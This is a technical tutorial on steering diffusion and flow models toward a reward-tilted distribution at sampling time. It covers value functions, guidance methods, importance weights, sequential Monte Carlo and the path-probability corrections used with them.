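# Tilting Diffusion and Flow Models Toward a Reward at Sampling Time, and Tracking the Sample Weights

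## Diffusion and flow models, and what it means to tilt them

Diffusion models and flow models are neural networks that generate data by gradually turning random noise into a sample, such as an image, a video clip, a molecule or a protein structure. Training fits the model to the distribution of its examples, but users often want something narrower, such as images that match a prompt closely or molecules that bind well to a particular protein. If a function can score finished samples for the desired quality, users can either train the model further to raise its scores or leave the model unchanged and change only the sampling procedure. The second approach aims to sample from the *tilted distribution*, in which each sample's probability is proportional to its original probability times the exponential of its score. To target this distribution exactly, the sampler gives each sample a weight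 and updates it as the sample forms.

Below, the pretrained network is the *base model*, and its parameters never change. The scoring function is the *reward*, r(x).

### From noise to data

A flow model starts from a random point x₀ with as many coordinates as the data (for an image, one per pixel value and colour), each of them standard Gaussian noise. It then moves the point continuously from time t = 0, where everything is noise, to time t = 1, where everything is data. The network supplies a *velocity* b_t(x), which gives a direction and a speed for every time and every location. To sample, one follows the arrows:

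dx_t/dt = b_t(x_t)

This is an ordinary differential equation, or ODE. A computer solves it in small steps and calls the network at each step.

What matters for the output is the whole cloud of possible points. Write ρ_t for its density at time t, so that ρ₀ is the Gaussian and ρ₁ is the distribution of finished samples. The density obeys the continuity equation:

∂ρ_t/∂t = −∇·(b_t ρ_t)

The right-hand side is the net flow of points into each small region. Points never appear or vanish, so density changes only through this flow. *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026) describes the equation as "in–out bookkeeping", in which density rises where more points arrive than leave and falls where the opposite happens.

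The velocity is defined using mixtures (1−t)x₀ + t x₁ of a noise point x₀ and a data point x₁. As t grows, each mixture moves along a straight line in the direction x₁ − x₀. Lines from many different pairs cross at each location x, and the velocity there is their average direction, b_t(x) = E[x₁ − x₀ | the mixture is at x]. *Stochastic Interpolants* (Albergo, Boffi and Vanden-Eijnden, 2023) proves for a broad family of mixtures that this average velocity transports the noise density exactly to the data density. The velocity is also the unique minimiser of a squared-error loss, so a network can learn it by regression, without simulating trajectories during training.

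### Adding noise without changing the densities

Sampling need not be deterministic. The extra ingredient is the *score*, s_t(x) = ∇ log ρ_t(x), an arrow that points towards places where the cloud is denser. For the straight-line mixture the score costs nothing extra. Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, give the conversion s_t(x) = (t b_t(x) − x)/(1−t). With both arrows in hand, one can sample from a stochastic differential equation, or SDE:

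dx_t = [b_t(x_t) + ε_t s_t(x_t)] dt + √(2ε_t) dW_t

Here dW_t is a tiny independent Gaussian increment, and ε_t ≥ 0 is the *noise level*, which the user can choose freely at each time. Setting ε_t to zero gives back the ODE.

It is not obvious that random kicks should leave the model's output distribution intact. The Fokker–Planck equation, which extends the continuity equation to noisy motion, shows why they do:

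∂ρ_t/∂t = −∇·((b_t + ε_t s_t) ρ_t) + ε_t Δρ_t

The last term describes how the noise spreads the points out. Since ∇log ρ_t = ∇ρ_t/ρ_t, the product s_t ρ_t equals ∇ρ_t, so the score contributes −ε_t Δρ_t to the first term. This cancels the last term at any noise level, because the score pulls points inward as fast as the noise spreads them, and only the continuity equation remains.

For example, if the data are one-dimensional and standard Gaussian, then at t = ½ the mixture is Gaussian with variance ½, the velocity is zero, and the score is −2x. The SDE at that instant is dx = −2εx dt + √(2ε) dW. The pull towards zero and the noise both grow with ε, and they balance at variance ½ for every ε.

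Individual trajectories do change. The ODE takes each starting noise to a single finished sample, while the SDE can take it to a range of samples, which widens as ε grows. Albergo and colleagues stress that these are different random processes with the same density at each time. The densities match only if the velocity and score are exact. Learned ones contain errors, and the noise level affects how those errors build up. Damsholt, Frellsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Fast Sampling for Flows and Diffusions*, worked out the noise level that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between exact and learned trajectories. For the straight-line mixture it is (1−t)/t, which is infinite at t = 0 and so can't be used there unmodified.

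### Diffusion models in the same terms

Diffusion models are built on a process that gradually shrinks each data point and adds noise until only noise is left. A network learns the score of the noisy data at every stage, and a sampler uses the score to run the process backwards.

A diffusion model differs from a flow model mostly in its coordinates. After the standard noising process runs for a time τ, a data point x₁ becomes e^(−τ) x₁ + √(1−e^(−2τ)) z, where z is Gaussian noise. Substituting t = e^(−τ), as Albergo and colleagues do, gives t x₁ + √(1−t²) z. This is also a mixture of noise and data running from t = 0 to t = 1, with slightly different coefficients from the straight line. It has a velocity and a score, and the ODE and SDE above apply to it unchanged.

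The choice of network output also matters little. Many diffusion networks estimate the noise in a noisy sample, or the clean sample behind it, instead of a velocity. Damsholt and colleagues prove that any one of these quantities determines the others once the mixing recipe is fixed. On the straight path, the estimated clean sample is x_t + (1−t)b_t and the estimated noise is x_t − t b_t (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *Timestep Weighting*). One can therefore run a diffusion model deterministically and a flow model with noise. Many diffusion papers use the opposite time convention, with data at time 0 and noise at the end.

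### The tilted distribution

A reward might be a learned prediction of human preference, a vision-language model's judgement of how well an image fits its prompt, or a classifier's log-probability for some attribute. Given such a reward and a strength λ > 0, the tilted distribution is

ρ̂₁(x) = ρ₁(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(λ r(x)) over the base model's samples.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) calls this target "a standard way to formalize alignment" for diffusion models. Since λ only rescales the reward, many papers absorb it into r and write exp(r).

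The tilted distribution depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to every reward leaves it unchanged. If sample x scores one point higher than sample y, the tilt multiplies the odds of x against y by e^λ. A sample that is impossible under the base model stays impossible after tilting, however high its reward.

Why an exponential, and not some other increasing function? The usual justification starts from a trade-off. Suppose one may pick any distribution μ and wants a high average reward without straying far from the base model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the straying. KL(μ‖ρ₁) is the average, over samples from μ, of log(μ(x)/ρ₁(x)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The quantity to maximise is

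J(μ) = E_μ[r(x)] − (1/λ) KL(μ‖ρ₁)

so a large λ makes straying cheap. Now write out the divergence from μ to the tilted distribution instead. Because log ρ̂₁ = log ρ₁ + λr − log Z,

KL(μ‖ρ̂₁) = KL(μ‖ρ₁) − λ E_μ[r(x)] + log Z

Divide by λ and rearrange:

J(μ) = (1/λ) log Z − (1/λ) KL(μ‖ρ̂₁)

The first term does not depend on μ. The second is never positive and is zero only when μ is the tilted distribution, so the tilted distribution is the unique maximiser. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes that, by the same identity, any other μ falls short of the optimum by exactly (1/λ) KL(μ‖ρ̂₁).

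The argument needs Z to be finite. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that this always holds when the reward has an upper bound. He also describes how researchers have repeatedly rediscovered the result, in statistical physics, in control theory in the 2000s, and in work on fine-tuning language models. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty optimizes the same J(μ) by changing the network's parameters.

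The tilted distribution can also be read as a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior and exp(r) as the likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) develops this reading for language models. If r(x) is the log-probability that x has a certain label and λ = 1, the tilted distribution is the base model's distribution conditional on that label.

### A mode with one per cent of the probability

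Suppose the base model's samples fall into two groups, or modes. A common one holds 99% of the probability and earns reward 0. A rare one holds 1% and earns reward 3. With λ = 1 the tilt multiplies the rare mode's probability by e³ ≈ 20.1, and after renormalising its share is

0.01 × 20.1 / (0.01 × 20.1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.17

The rare mode has grown seventeenfold and is still in the minority. The trade-off behind J(μ) shows up if one tries other shares by hand, keeping each mode's internal make-up as it was:

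| Share of the rare mode | Average reward | KL from the base model | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (base model) | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 17% (tilted) | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.61 | −0.11 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 4.61 | −1.61 |

Sending every sample to the rare mode earns the full reward, but the divergence of log 100 is larger than that reward. The rare mode would need a reward advantage of log 99, about 4.6, to receive half the samples. With the original reward, doubling the strength to λ = 2 raises the rare mode's share to 80%.

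A mode's share after tilting depends on its starting share as well as its reward. For two modes that start equally likely and have a reward gap R, *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) gives the better mode's share as 1/(1 + e^(−λR)). With the same gap of 3, that share is 95%, compared with 17% for the mode that started at 1%.

The tilt favours high-reward samples but does not exclude low-reward ones. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) proves that no finite tilt can guarantee that every sample meets a minimum score.

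Within a single mode, the same compromise shifts and narrows the distribution. Suppose the base is a standard Gaussian in one dimension and the reward is −(x−3)², which peaks at 3. At λ = 1, the tilted distribution is Gaussian with variance ⅓ and mean 2, two-thirds of the way from the base mean to the reward's peak.

### Reweighting finished samples

The simplest way to reach the tilted distribution leaves the sampling alone. Draw N finished samples x₁, …, x_N from the base model (the subscripts here number the samples) and give each the *importance weight* w_i = exp(λ r(x_i)). To estimate the tilted average of any quantity h, such as the fraction of images with a red car, compute

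Σ w_i h(x_i) / Σ w_i

Statisticians call this estimate self-normalised, because dividing by the sum of the weights removes the unknown Z. The division introduces a small bias, since a ratio of two noisy averages is not right on average even when each of them is. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, note that this bias typically shrinks like 1/N, faster than the random error, but can be substantial when N is small. To get samples instead of averages, draw from the N candidates with probabilities proportional to their weights.

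Uneven weights waste samples. The usual gauge is the *effective sample size*:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size equals N when all weights are the same and 1 when one sample has all the weight. It approximates the number of direct draws from the target that would give an equally precise estimate, an idea that goes back to a 1992 report by the statistician Augustine Kong. For large N it approaches N/(1+χ²), where χ² (the chi-squared divergence) is the variance of the weights after they are scaled to have mean 1.

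In the two-mode example, a batch of 100 draws contains one rare sample on average. If it contains exactly one, that sample carries 17% of the total weight and the ESS is about 28. The estimate of the rare mode's share is right, but a single image represents the whole mode. However, 37% of batches of this size contain no rare sample. All the weights are then equal and the ESS is 100, its maximum, even though the mode that should hold 17% of the probability is missing. Elvira and colleagues list this among the formula's defects, because the ESS depends only on the weights and not on where the samples lie.

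### Why reweighting fails when high reward is rare

Drawing more samples solves the two-mode problem, but other problems are harder to solve this way. Suppose an image has 100 independent details, the base model gets each one right half the time, and the reward is 2.2 per correct detail. Since e^2.2 is about 9, the tilt raises the odds of getting each detail right from even to about 9 to 1, so a typical tilted image has about 90 correct details, compared with 50 for a typical base image. The best of a thousand base images will have around 66. Reweighting can put all the weight on that image, but it cannot produce one with 90.

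Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that roughly exp(KL) draws are necessary and sufficient when the log of the density ratio stays close to its mean under the target, as it commonly does in large systems. Here KL is the divergence from the target to the distribution that supplies the samples. The paper works through the biased-coin problem that underlies the image example. Each detail in an image contributes 0.37 to the divergence and a hundred contribute 36.8, which means about exp(36.8) ≈ 10¹⁶ images are needed, give or take a few powers of ten. The chi-squared divergence behind the ESS formula gives a larger number, about 3 × 10²¹. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which restates the exp(KL) threshold for rare events, attributes such gaps to the sensitivity of second moments to rare, very large weights.

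Below the threshold, the failure is hard to notice. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the self-normalised estimate then almost surely puts all its weight in a region that has very little probability under the target. Reweighting a thousand images would consistently suggest that about 66 correct details is the best achievable result.

Raising λ does not help when the set of candidates is fixed. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier* proves that as λ grows, the top-scoring candidate's share of the weight tends to one and the sampler returns copies of that candidate.

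Real attributes can be this rare. In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) wanted to generate toxic text with a text diffusion model, to help test and train systems that recognise it. The base model produced toxic text 0.3% of the time. At that rate, a batch of eight draws contains none about 98% of the time.

The solution is to intervene before the samples are finished. If the 100 details settled one at a time, and we could reweight the images and copy the promising ones after each, the divergence at each correction would be 0.37 instead of 36.8. A real model settles its details jointly and gradually, and the reward applies only to finished samples, so a sampler needs some way to score unfinished ones. It can also push trajectories towards high reward as they move. The ideal push depends on the value function,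 which is the log of the expected exp(reward) of the finished sample given the current noisy one. This function is rarely available. Any push, even the ideal one, also changes the distribution of the finished samples, so exp(λr) is no longer the right weight for them.

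## The drift that would sample the tilted distribution exactly

With the ideal push, sampling needs no weights at all. To define it, let r absorb the strength λ, and run the base model as the SDE with noise level ε_t. Many finished samples can grow out of a half-finished one, because the remaining noise is still to come. Call these its completions. The *value function* averages over them:

V_t(x) = log E[exp(r(x₁)) | x_t = x]

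At t = 1 the sample is final, so V₁ = r. Before that, V is higher than the expected reward while the final reward is still uncertain. For the two modes from before, with rewards 0 and 3, V = log(1 − p + p e³), where p is the probability that a trajectory now at x ends in the rare mode with reward 3. At p = ½, V is 2.36 and the expected reward is 1.5.

### Steering by the value function

Suppose every trajectory of the base SDE counted in proportion to exp(r(x₁)), evaluated at its own endpoint. The endpoints would then follow the tilted distribution. To generate trajectories with these altered probabilities directly, look at one short step of length dt. The base step is Gaussian with variance 2ε_t dt in each coordinate. Each place y where it might land should now count in proportion to exp(V(y)), the average final factor of the trajectories that pass through y. Over such a short distance V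 is almost linear, and multiplying a Gaussian of variance v by an exponential of slope g shifts its mean by vg without changing its width. The mean of each step therefore moves by 2ε_t∇V_t dt:

dx_t = [b_t + ε_t s_t + 2ε_t∇V_t] dt + √(2ε_t) dW_t

Probabilists call this change Doob's h-transform, with h = exp(V). If the starting distribution is right (discussed below), the density at time t is proportional to ρ_t exp(V_t), which at t = 1 is the tilted distribution. In the two-mode example, a trajectory with a 1% chance of reaching the rare mode under the base process has a 17% chance under the steered one.

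The factor of 2 arises because half of the push changes the velocity and the other half keeps the noise in balance, now that the density has score s_t + ∇V_t instead of s_t. An ODE has no noise to balance, so it needs only the first half. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the velocity b_t + ε_t∇V_t passes through the same densities with no noise added, where ε_t is still the noise level used to define V.

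The value function also solves an equation of its own. Along base trajectories exp(V_t(x_t)) neither rises nor falls on average, since it is already the expectation of a fixed final quantity. Writing this out for V gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation:

∂_t V_t + (b_t + ε_t s_t)·∇V_t + ε_t ΔV_t + ε_t‖∇V_t‖² = 0, with V₁ = r

The first three terms are the average rate of change of V along a base trajectory, and the squared term comes from taking the logarithm. We solve the equation backwards in time from the reward at t = 1.

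The equation's name comes from control theory, where V has a second interpretation. Suppose a controller can add any drift u to the base SDE, with a penalty of ‖u‖²/(4ε_t) per unit of time. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that V_t(x) is the highest expected reward, minus the expected total penalty, that the controller can achieve from x, and that the drift 2ε_t∇V_t achieves it. The expected total penalty equals the KL divergence between steered and base trajectories with the same start, so the controller faces the trade-off J(μ) from the previous section, applied to whole trajectories.

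### The starting noise

Counting trajectories by exp(r(x₁)) also changes where they begin. A starting noise x₀ that tends to lead to good samples should turn up more often, by a factor proportional to exp(V₀(x₀)). The extra drift can't arrange this, because it acts only after the start. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, a method for reward fine-tuning, worked out what happens if one draws x₀ from the ordinary Gaussian anyway. The steered process then multiplies the base probability of each pair (x₀, x₁) by

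exp(r(x₁) − V₀(x₀))

The second term is an unwanted penalty on promising starting points. With no noise, x₀ determines x₁, so V₀(x₀) equals r(x₁). The penalty then cancels the reward completely, and the samples are those of the base model.

One remedy is to tilt the distribution of the starting noise. The 2025 tutorial *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* notes that this is technically required whenever the start is random. But sampling the noise from a tilted distribution is the same kind of problem as the original one, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that earlier work trained an auxiliary model to do it.

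The alternative is to make V₀ constant. *D-DOIT* (2026) states that starting from the untilted initial distribution is exact only if the tilt would leave that distribution unchanged. This holds for every reward if the base process is *memoryless*, meaning that the finished sample is independent of the initial noise. V₀ then equals log Z everywhere.

On the straight-line mixture, the process is memoryless at the noise level ε_t = (1−t)/t, which Damsholt and colleagues derived for another purpose. Followed backwards from a finished sample x₁, a trajectory with this much noise is a gradual noising process. Its position at time t is Gaussian with mean t x₁ and standard deviation 1−t, so at t = 0 it is independent of x₁.

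*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) describes the usual workaround for the infinite noise at t = 0, which is to cap it and take smaller steps. A capped process keeps some memory. Dandapanthula and Boffi derive the resulting error exactly for Gaussian data and a quadratic reward. Take the earlier example of a standard Gaussian base and the reward −(x−3)². With the exact value function, an untilted start and a constant noise level, their formulas give:

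| Noise level | Mean of the samples | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.84 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1.97 | 0.33 |
| (1−t)/t (memoryless) | 2 | 0.33 |

Too little noise leaves the samples too close to the base model. A constant noise level of 1 is nearly enough here, but a single Gaussian is an easy case. When the data have well-separated modes, each trajectory settles into one of them early, before moderate noise can remove the influence of its starting point.

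### Why the value function is out of reach

For a memoryless process V₀ is log Z, so estimating it from completions of pure noise is the same reweighting problem as in the previous section. For the image with 100 independent details, the estimate would take about 10¹⁶ completions, because the average of exp(r) comes almost entirely from completions with rewards far above typical. Estimation gets easier as details are determined, but steering matters most before then. A better algorithm can't always remove the difficulty, since Dandapanthula and Boffi cite work by Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi showing that exact tilting is NP-hard even for certain quadratic rewards.

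Drawing the completions is also expensive, since each one is a simulation from t to 1, and the sampler needs a new batch at every step. What they are for is easiest to see from the gradient. At the memoryless noise level, an identity behind one of the estimators of Potaptchik and colleagues reduces to

∇V_t(x) = t/(1−t)² · (E_r[x₁ | x_t = x] − E[x₁ | x_t = x])

where E is the average over completions and E_r is the same average with each completion weighted by exp(r). The ideal push points from the average completion towards the average high-reward one. If only 1% of completions reach the rare mode, a batch of eight misses it 92% of the time, and nothing in the batch then points towards it.

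Averaging over many small batches doesn't fix this, because V is the logarithm of an average. In the same example, the true value of V is 0.17. With eight completions per batch, the estimate of V is 0 in most batches and about 1.2 or more in the rest, and its mean is only 0.10. *Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) identifies this logarithm as the reason a finite number of completions can't in general give an unbiased estimate of the push.

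The bias can badly distort the output. Dandapanthula and Boffi analyse the common estimator that differentiates the reward through each completion. For the Gaussian example, with one fresh completion per step, memoryless noise and very small steps, their formulas give samples with mean 3.23, which is past the reward's peak at 3, and variance 0.14. The tilted distribution has mean 2 and variance 0.33. Using a single completion replaces the log of the average exp(r) with the average of r, which makes the push too strong in this example by a factor of 1 + 2v, where v is the variance of the completions. Using k completions moves the outcome by a distance of at most order √log k. Damping the push by dividing it by 1 + 2v takes less computation than using more completions. On the image model FLUX.1, with a reward for blueness, the undamped push removed the orange from a fox's fur, while the damped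 push coloured the sweater and background and left the fox orange.

Damping does not correct how samples are divided between modes. If the reward is flat within each of two equally likely, symmetric modes, its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that half the samples then end in the worse mode for any finite number of completions, however large the difference in reward between the modes.

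Some estimators avoid differentiating the reward. *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (2026) adds an estimate of ∇V to the score using only the completions' reward values and the gradient of their log-probability with respect to x. This suits rewards with no usable gradient, but the estimate still involves the logarithm. In a test with Gaussian data and a linear reward, Takakura and colleagues found a large bias in this type of estimator and none in the type that differentiates the reward. They propose instead following the gradient of the plain expected reward E[r(x₁) | x_t], which completions can estimate without bias. They prove that this raises the average reward, but it no longer targets the tilted distribution because it follows the gradient of a different function.

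### What practical guidance follows instead

*Guidance* means adding the gradient of some function of the half-finished sample to the sampling dynamics. In the earliest widely used form of guidance, this function was close to the value function. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used the gradient of a classifier to steer a diffusion model towards a class of images. If r(x) is the log-probability that x belongs to the class, then the average of exp(r) over completions of x_t is the probability that x_t will turn into a member of the class. A classifier trained on noisy images estimates this probability, so classifier guidance with an unscaled gradient is Doob's h-transform with a learned V.

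Practitioners usually multiply the gradient by a factor w above 1, which Dhariwal and Nichol present as a way of trading diversity for fidelity. The scaled gradient no longer matches the theory, even for the reward w·r, because the value function for that reward is the log of the average of exp(w·r), not w times the original V.

Training a noise-aware version of every new reward is laborious. Diffusion posterior sampling, or DPS, which Chung, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced for reconstructing images from noisy measurements, skips that step. The reward there is the log-likelihood of the measurement given the finished image. DPS replaces all the completions with their mean, a prediction the network supplies in a single evaluation:

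V_t(x) ≈ r(E[x₁ | x_t = x])

This is accurate near t = 1, when the completions hardly differ. Earlier, the mean of several plausible images may not itself be plausible. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, checked the approximation against a reference that is computed from a finite set of training examples and approaches the exact answer as the set grows. Depending on its strength setting, DPS gave the measurement too much or too little influence at intermediate times. It could give modes the wrong share of the samples, produce images that were inconsistent with the measurement, or produce images that matched the measurement but that the base model would not generate. When a Gaussian cloud replaced the completions, trajectories tended to settle into a mode too early. The errors appeared even with linear measurements, Gaussian noise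 and a single correct mode, provided that the base distribution had several modes.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Flow*, argue that DPS makes more sense as an approximation to a different problem. Their method, Flow Map Reward Guidance (FMRG), gives up the tilted distribution and asks how best to steer one noiseless trajectory. The control u should minimise

∫₀¹ ‖u_t‖²/(2λ) dt − r(x₁), where dx_t/dt = b_t(x_t) + u_t

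The exact solution is circular, because the best push at time t depends on where the optimally steered trajectory will end. For small λ the trajectory stays close to the base model's own, and the push becomes

u_t(x) = λ∇[r(X_{t,1}(x))]

Here X_{t,1} is the flow map, a network that jumps from time t to the end of the base model's deterministic trajectory. The error is of order λ². At any λ, the formula also gives the best push for a controller that can act only for the next instant. Replacing the flow map with a single large step of the ODE solver gives the DPS formula.

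Differentiating through the flow map has a second benefit. Huang and colleagues prove that when the data lie on a smooth surface within the space of all images, the differentiation removes the components of the reward's gradient that point off the surface. A variant that skips the differentiation takes less compute and reached higher rewards in some cases, but with visible artefacts.

FMRG needs little computation. On GenEval, which uses object detectors to check whether images match the prompt, the unguided flow map scored 0.67. FMRG scored 0.77 with 20 network evaluations and 0.80 with 100. In the same comparison, the flow-map search of Sabour and colleagues scored 0.77 with 1,400 evaluations. Sabour and colleagues had reported 0.79 for their search, so the saving in computation is a firmer result than the small lead in accuracy.

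FMRG is fast, but it reduces sample diversity. In the Gaussian example, it moves every endpoint the same fraction of the way towards the reward's peak. If λ is chosen so that the mean is 2, matching the tilted distribution, that fraction is two-thirds and the variance is 1/9, when it should be 1/3. At λ = 1 the variance is only 0.002. Huang and colleagues recommend switching guidance off partway to limit this contraction, and for human-preference rewards they found that stopping at t = 0.25 improved GenEval scores at every budget. In the Gaussian example, stopping early only changes the fraction, so no setting gets both the mean and the variance right.

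A function r_t(x) used in place of V_t is called an *intermediate reward*. Suppose r₁ is the true reward r, and the sampler steers with 2ε_t∇r_t. Substituting r_t into the left-hand side of the HJB equation leaves a remainder that varies with x, unless r_t differs from V_t only by a constant at each time. The steered density then departs from ρ_t exp(r_t), and in general the final samples do not follow the tilted distribution. Sabour and colleagues show that guidance of half this strength, ε_t∇r_t, also leaves a mismatch, but with a different remainder. In both cases the remainder depends only on the velocity, the score and the chosen r_t, so a sampler can add it up along each trajectory. The total is the *log-weight* A_t, and counting each trajectory in proportion to exp(A_t) corrects the mismatch. For guidance of any strength, written as (ε_t + χ_t)∇r_t with a freely chosen χ_t, the log-weight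 equation is

dA_t/dt = ∂_t r_t + b_t·∇r_t + χ_t(Δr_t + s_t·∇r_t + ‖∇r_t‖²)

Here Δr_t is the Laplacian, the sum of the intermediate reward's second derivatives in each coordinate. Half-strength guidance is the case χ_t = 0, and the last term corrects for guidance that is stronger or weaker than that. At full strength, χ_t = ε_t, the right-hand side is the left-hand side of the HJB equation with r_t in place of V_t. If r₀ is zero, trajectories can start from ordinary noise with A₀ = 0, and the weighted samples follow the tilted distribution at t = 1.

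## Computing the weight as a ratio of path probabilities

The differential equation for the log-weight describes infinitely short steps, and for most choices of guidance it contains second derivatives of the intermediate reward. Real samplers take finite steps with Gaussian noise. For these samplers, the weight can also be computed from how likely the guided sampler was to take each step and how likely the unguided base model was to take the same step.

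### The weight of one trajectory

Run the base SDE in steps of length h. From a point x at time t, one step leads to

x′ = x + f h + √(2εh) z, where f = b_t(x) + ε s_t(x)

and z is standard Gaussian noise. The density of landing at x′ is therefore a Gaussian p(x′|x) with mean x + fh and variance 2εh in each coordinate. Guidance adds a vector g to the drift. The guided step has density q(x′|x), with the same variance and a mean shifted by gh. Statisticians call q the *proposal*.

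The base model produces a whole trajectory with probability density ρ₀(x₀) times the product of p over all steps. The guided sampler produces it with ρ₀(x₀) times the product of q. Each trajectory should count in proportion to its base probability times exp(r(x₁)), with λ again absorbed into r, so its weight is

w = exp(r(x₁)) · ∏ p(x′|x)/q(x′|x)

The intermediate reward r_t starts at zero and ends at r, so r(x₁) is the sum of its changes along the way. The log-weight A can then grow step by step:

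ΔA = r_{t+h}(x′) − r_t(x) + log p(x′|x) − log q(x′|x)

The two Gaussians have the same width, so their normalising constants cancel and the last two terms reduce to

log(p/q) = −h‖g‖²/(4ε) − √(h/(2ε)) g·z

The sampler has already drawn z and computed g, so this correction needs no further network evaluations. In one dimension with ε = ½, h = 0.01 and g = 2, a step with z = 1 lowers the log-weight by 0.22 and a step with z = −1 raises it by 0.18. A step that lands where the guidance pushes is more likely under the guided sampler than under the base model, so the correction lowers its weight.

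The weight contains no Laplacian of the reward because the sampler evaluates the reward at both ends of the step. A random displacement of variance 2εh per coordinate changes r_t by εhΔr_t on average, and the difference r_{t+h}(x′) − r_t(x) already includes that change. The reward's gradient is needed only if the guidance uses it.

The formula holds at any step size and with any errors in the network, because p describes the step the base sampler actually takes. It therefore tilts that sampler's output distribution, errors included. If 50 coarse steps produce blurred images, the weighted samples come from a tilted distribution of blurred images.

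### The continuous limit needs noise

As the steps shrink, the log-weight becomes

A_t = r_t(x_t) − ∫₀ᵗ ‖g‖²/(4ε) du − ∫₀ᵗ g·dW_u/√(2ε)

The two integrals are Girsanov's formula, which converts probabilities under one drift into probabilities under another. Both integrals have the noise level in the denominator. Without noise, the base model moves from x to a single point, and the guided sampler moves from x to a different point. The base model then gives the guided trajectory probability zero, and no finite weight can correct for that.

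A small amount of noise barely helps, because the log of the path ratio then has a large variance. If g has constant length 1 throughout the run, this variance is 1/(2ε), which is 1 at ε = ½ and 50 at ε = 0.01. Guidance proportional to ε, such as 2ε∇r_t, keeps the variance from growing without bound as ε shrinks, but the guidance itself also goes to zero.

The proposal must also use the same noise level as the base model. Over many short steps, the size of the random movements reveals the noise level, so a trajectory generated at one noise level is practically impossible under another.

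### From the twisted diffusion sampler to Feynman–Kac steering

In 2023, Wu, Trippe and colleagues used this weight in the twisted diffusion sampler, which generates samples that match a label or a measurement. Singhal and colleagues write that its proposal uses a gradient, as classifier guidance does, which restricts the method to differentiable rewards and continuous data.

Their own method, Feynman–Kac steering, drops both restrictions. It runs several trajectories, or particles, together and multiplies each particle's weight by p/q and by a factor G_t called a *potential*. At chosen times it resamples, copying particles with high weight, dropping those with low weight and resetting the weights. Repeatedly moving, reweighting and resampling a set of particles in this way is known as *sequential Monte Carlo*. A potential may depend on the particle's whole history. The only condition is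 that along every trajectory

∏ G_t = exp(λ r(x₁))

With G_t = 1 until the last step, this is plain reweighting of finished samples. Otherwise the potentials use r̂_t, an estimate of the final reward from the half-finished sample. Singhal and colleagues compare three schedules:

- The difference schedule uses exp(λ × the change in r̂ since the last check).
- The max schedule uses exp(λ × the highest r̂ so far).
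- The sum schedule uses exp(λ × the sum of all r̂ so far).

The last two would overshoot the required product, so their final potential divides out the excess. Suppose λ = 1, the estimates at two checks are 0.5 and 1.5, and the final reward is 1:

| Schedule | First check | Second check | End | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | e^0.5 | e^1 | e^−0.5 | e^1 |
| Max | e^0.5 | e^1.5 | e^−1 | e^1 |
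| Sum | e^0.5 | e^2 | e^−1.5 | e^1 |

The difference schedule corresponds to the sum of reward changes in the formula above. Strictly, its potentials multiply to exp(λ(r(x₁) − r̂₀(x₀))), because Singhal and colleagues set the first potential to 1. The r̂₀(x₀) term does not change the particles' relative weights if it is the same for every particle, as it is when r̂ is the reward of the exact average finished sample.

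All three schedules converge to the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows, but they behave differently with few particles. In their image experiments, Singhal and colleagues used λ = 10 and four particles, with four checks before the end. Under the max schedule, a particle whose reward is 0.5 higher than another's at every check gains a relative weight of e⁵ ≈ 150 each time, or e²⁰ in total. The final potential divides this by e¹⁵, but by then resampling has almost certainly removed the weaker particle. This is consistent with their results, in which the max schedule gave better prompt fidelity than the other two on every model, but less variety than the difference schedule.

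They also criticise the difference schedule for giving low scores to particles that reach the maximum reward early and can't improve. These low scores don't introduce a bias, because such a particle received its large factor earlier and should already have extra copies. With four particles, though, those copies can easily disappear.

The final potential matters most for the max and sum schedules. The published algorithm computes this potential but returns the particles without resampling, so a user who wants tilted samples has to apply that last weight.

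### Why the weight is not unique

A trajectory's weight is not a fixed property of the trajectory. For each step, choose a *backward kernel* c(x|x′), which is any probability density for the previous position given the next one. Cheng, Blessing and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, a generative model for glass-like materials, give the general weight

w = ρ̃(x₁)/ρ₀(x₀) · ∏ c(x|x′)/q(x′|x)

where ρ̃ is the target density without its normalising constant, here ρ₁ exp(r). To check that it is correct, average w·h(x₁) over guided trajectories, for any quantity h. The trajectory's own probability cancels ρ₀ and every q, which leaves ρ̃(x₁) h(x₁) times the product of the backward kernels. Integrate over the starting point first, then over the next position, and so on. Each kernel integrates to one and drops out, and the result is ∫ρ̃ h, whatever the kernels were.

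Because this holds for every h, the average weight of the trajectories that end at a given x must be ρ̃(x)/q₁(x), where q₁ is the density of the guided sampler's finished samples. This average does not depend on the backward kernels, which only determine how widely the weights scatter around it. The scatter vanishes when c is the exact time reversal of the guided sampler.

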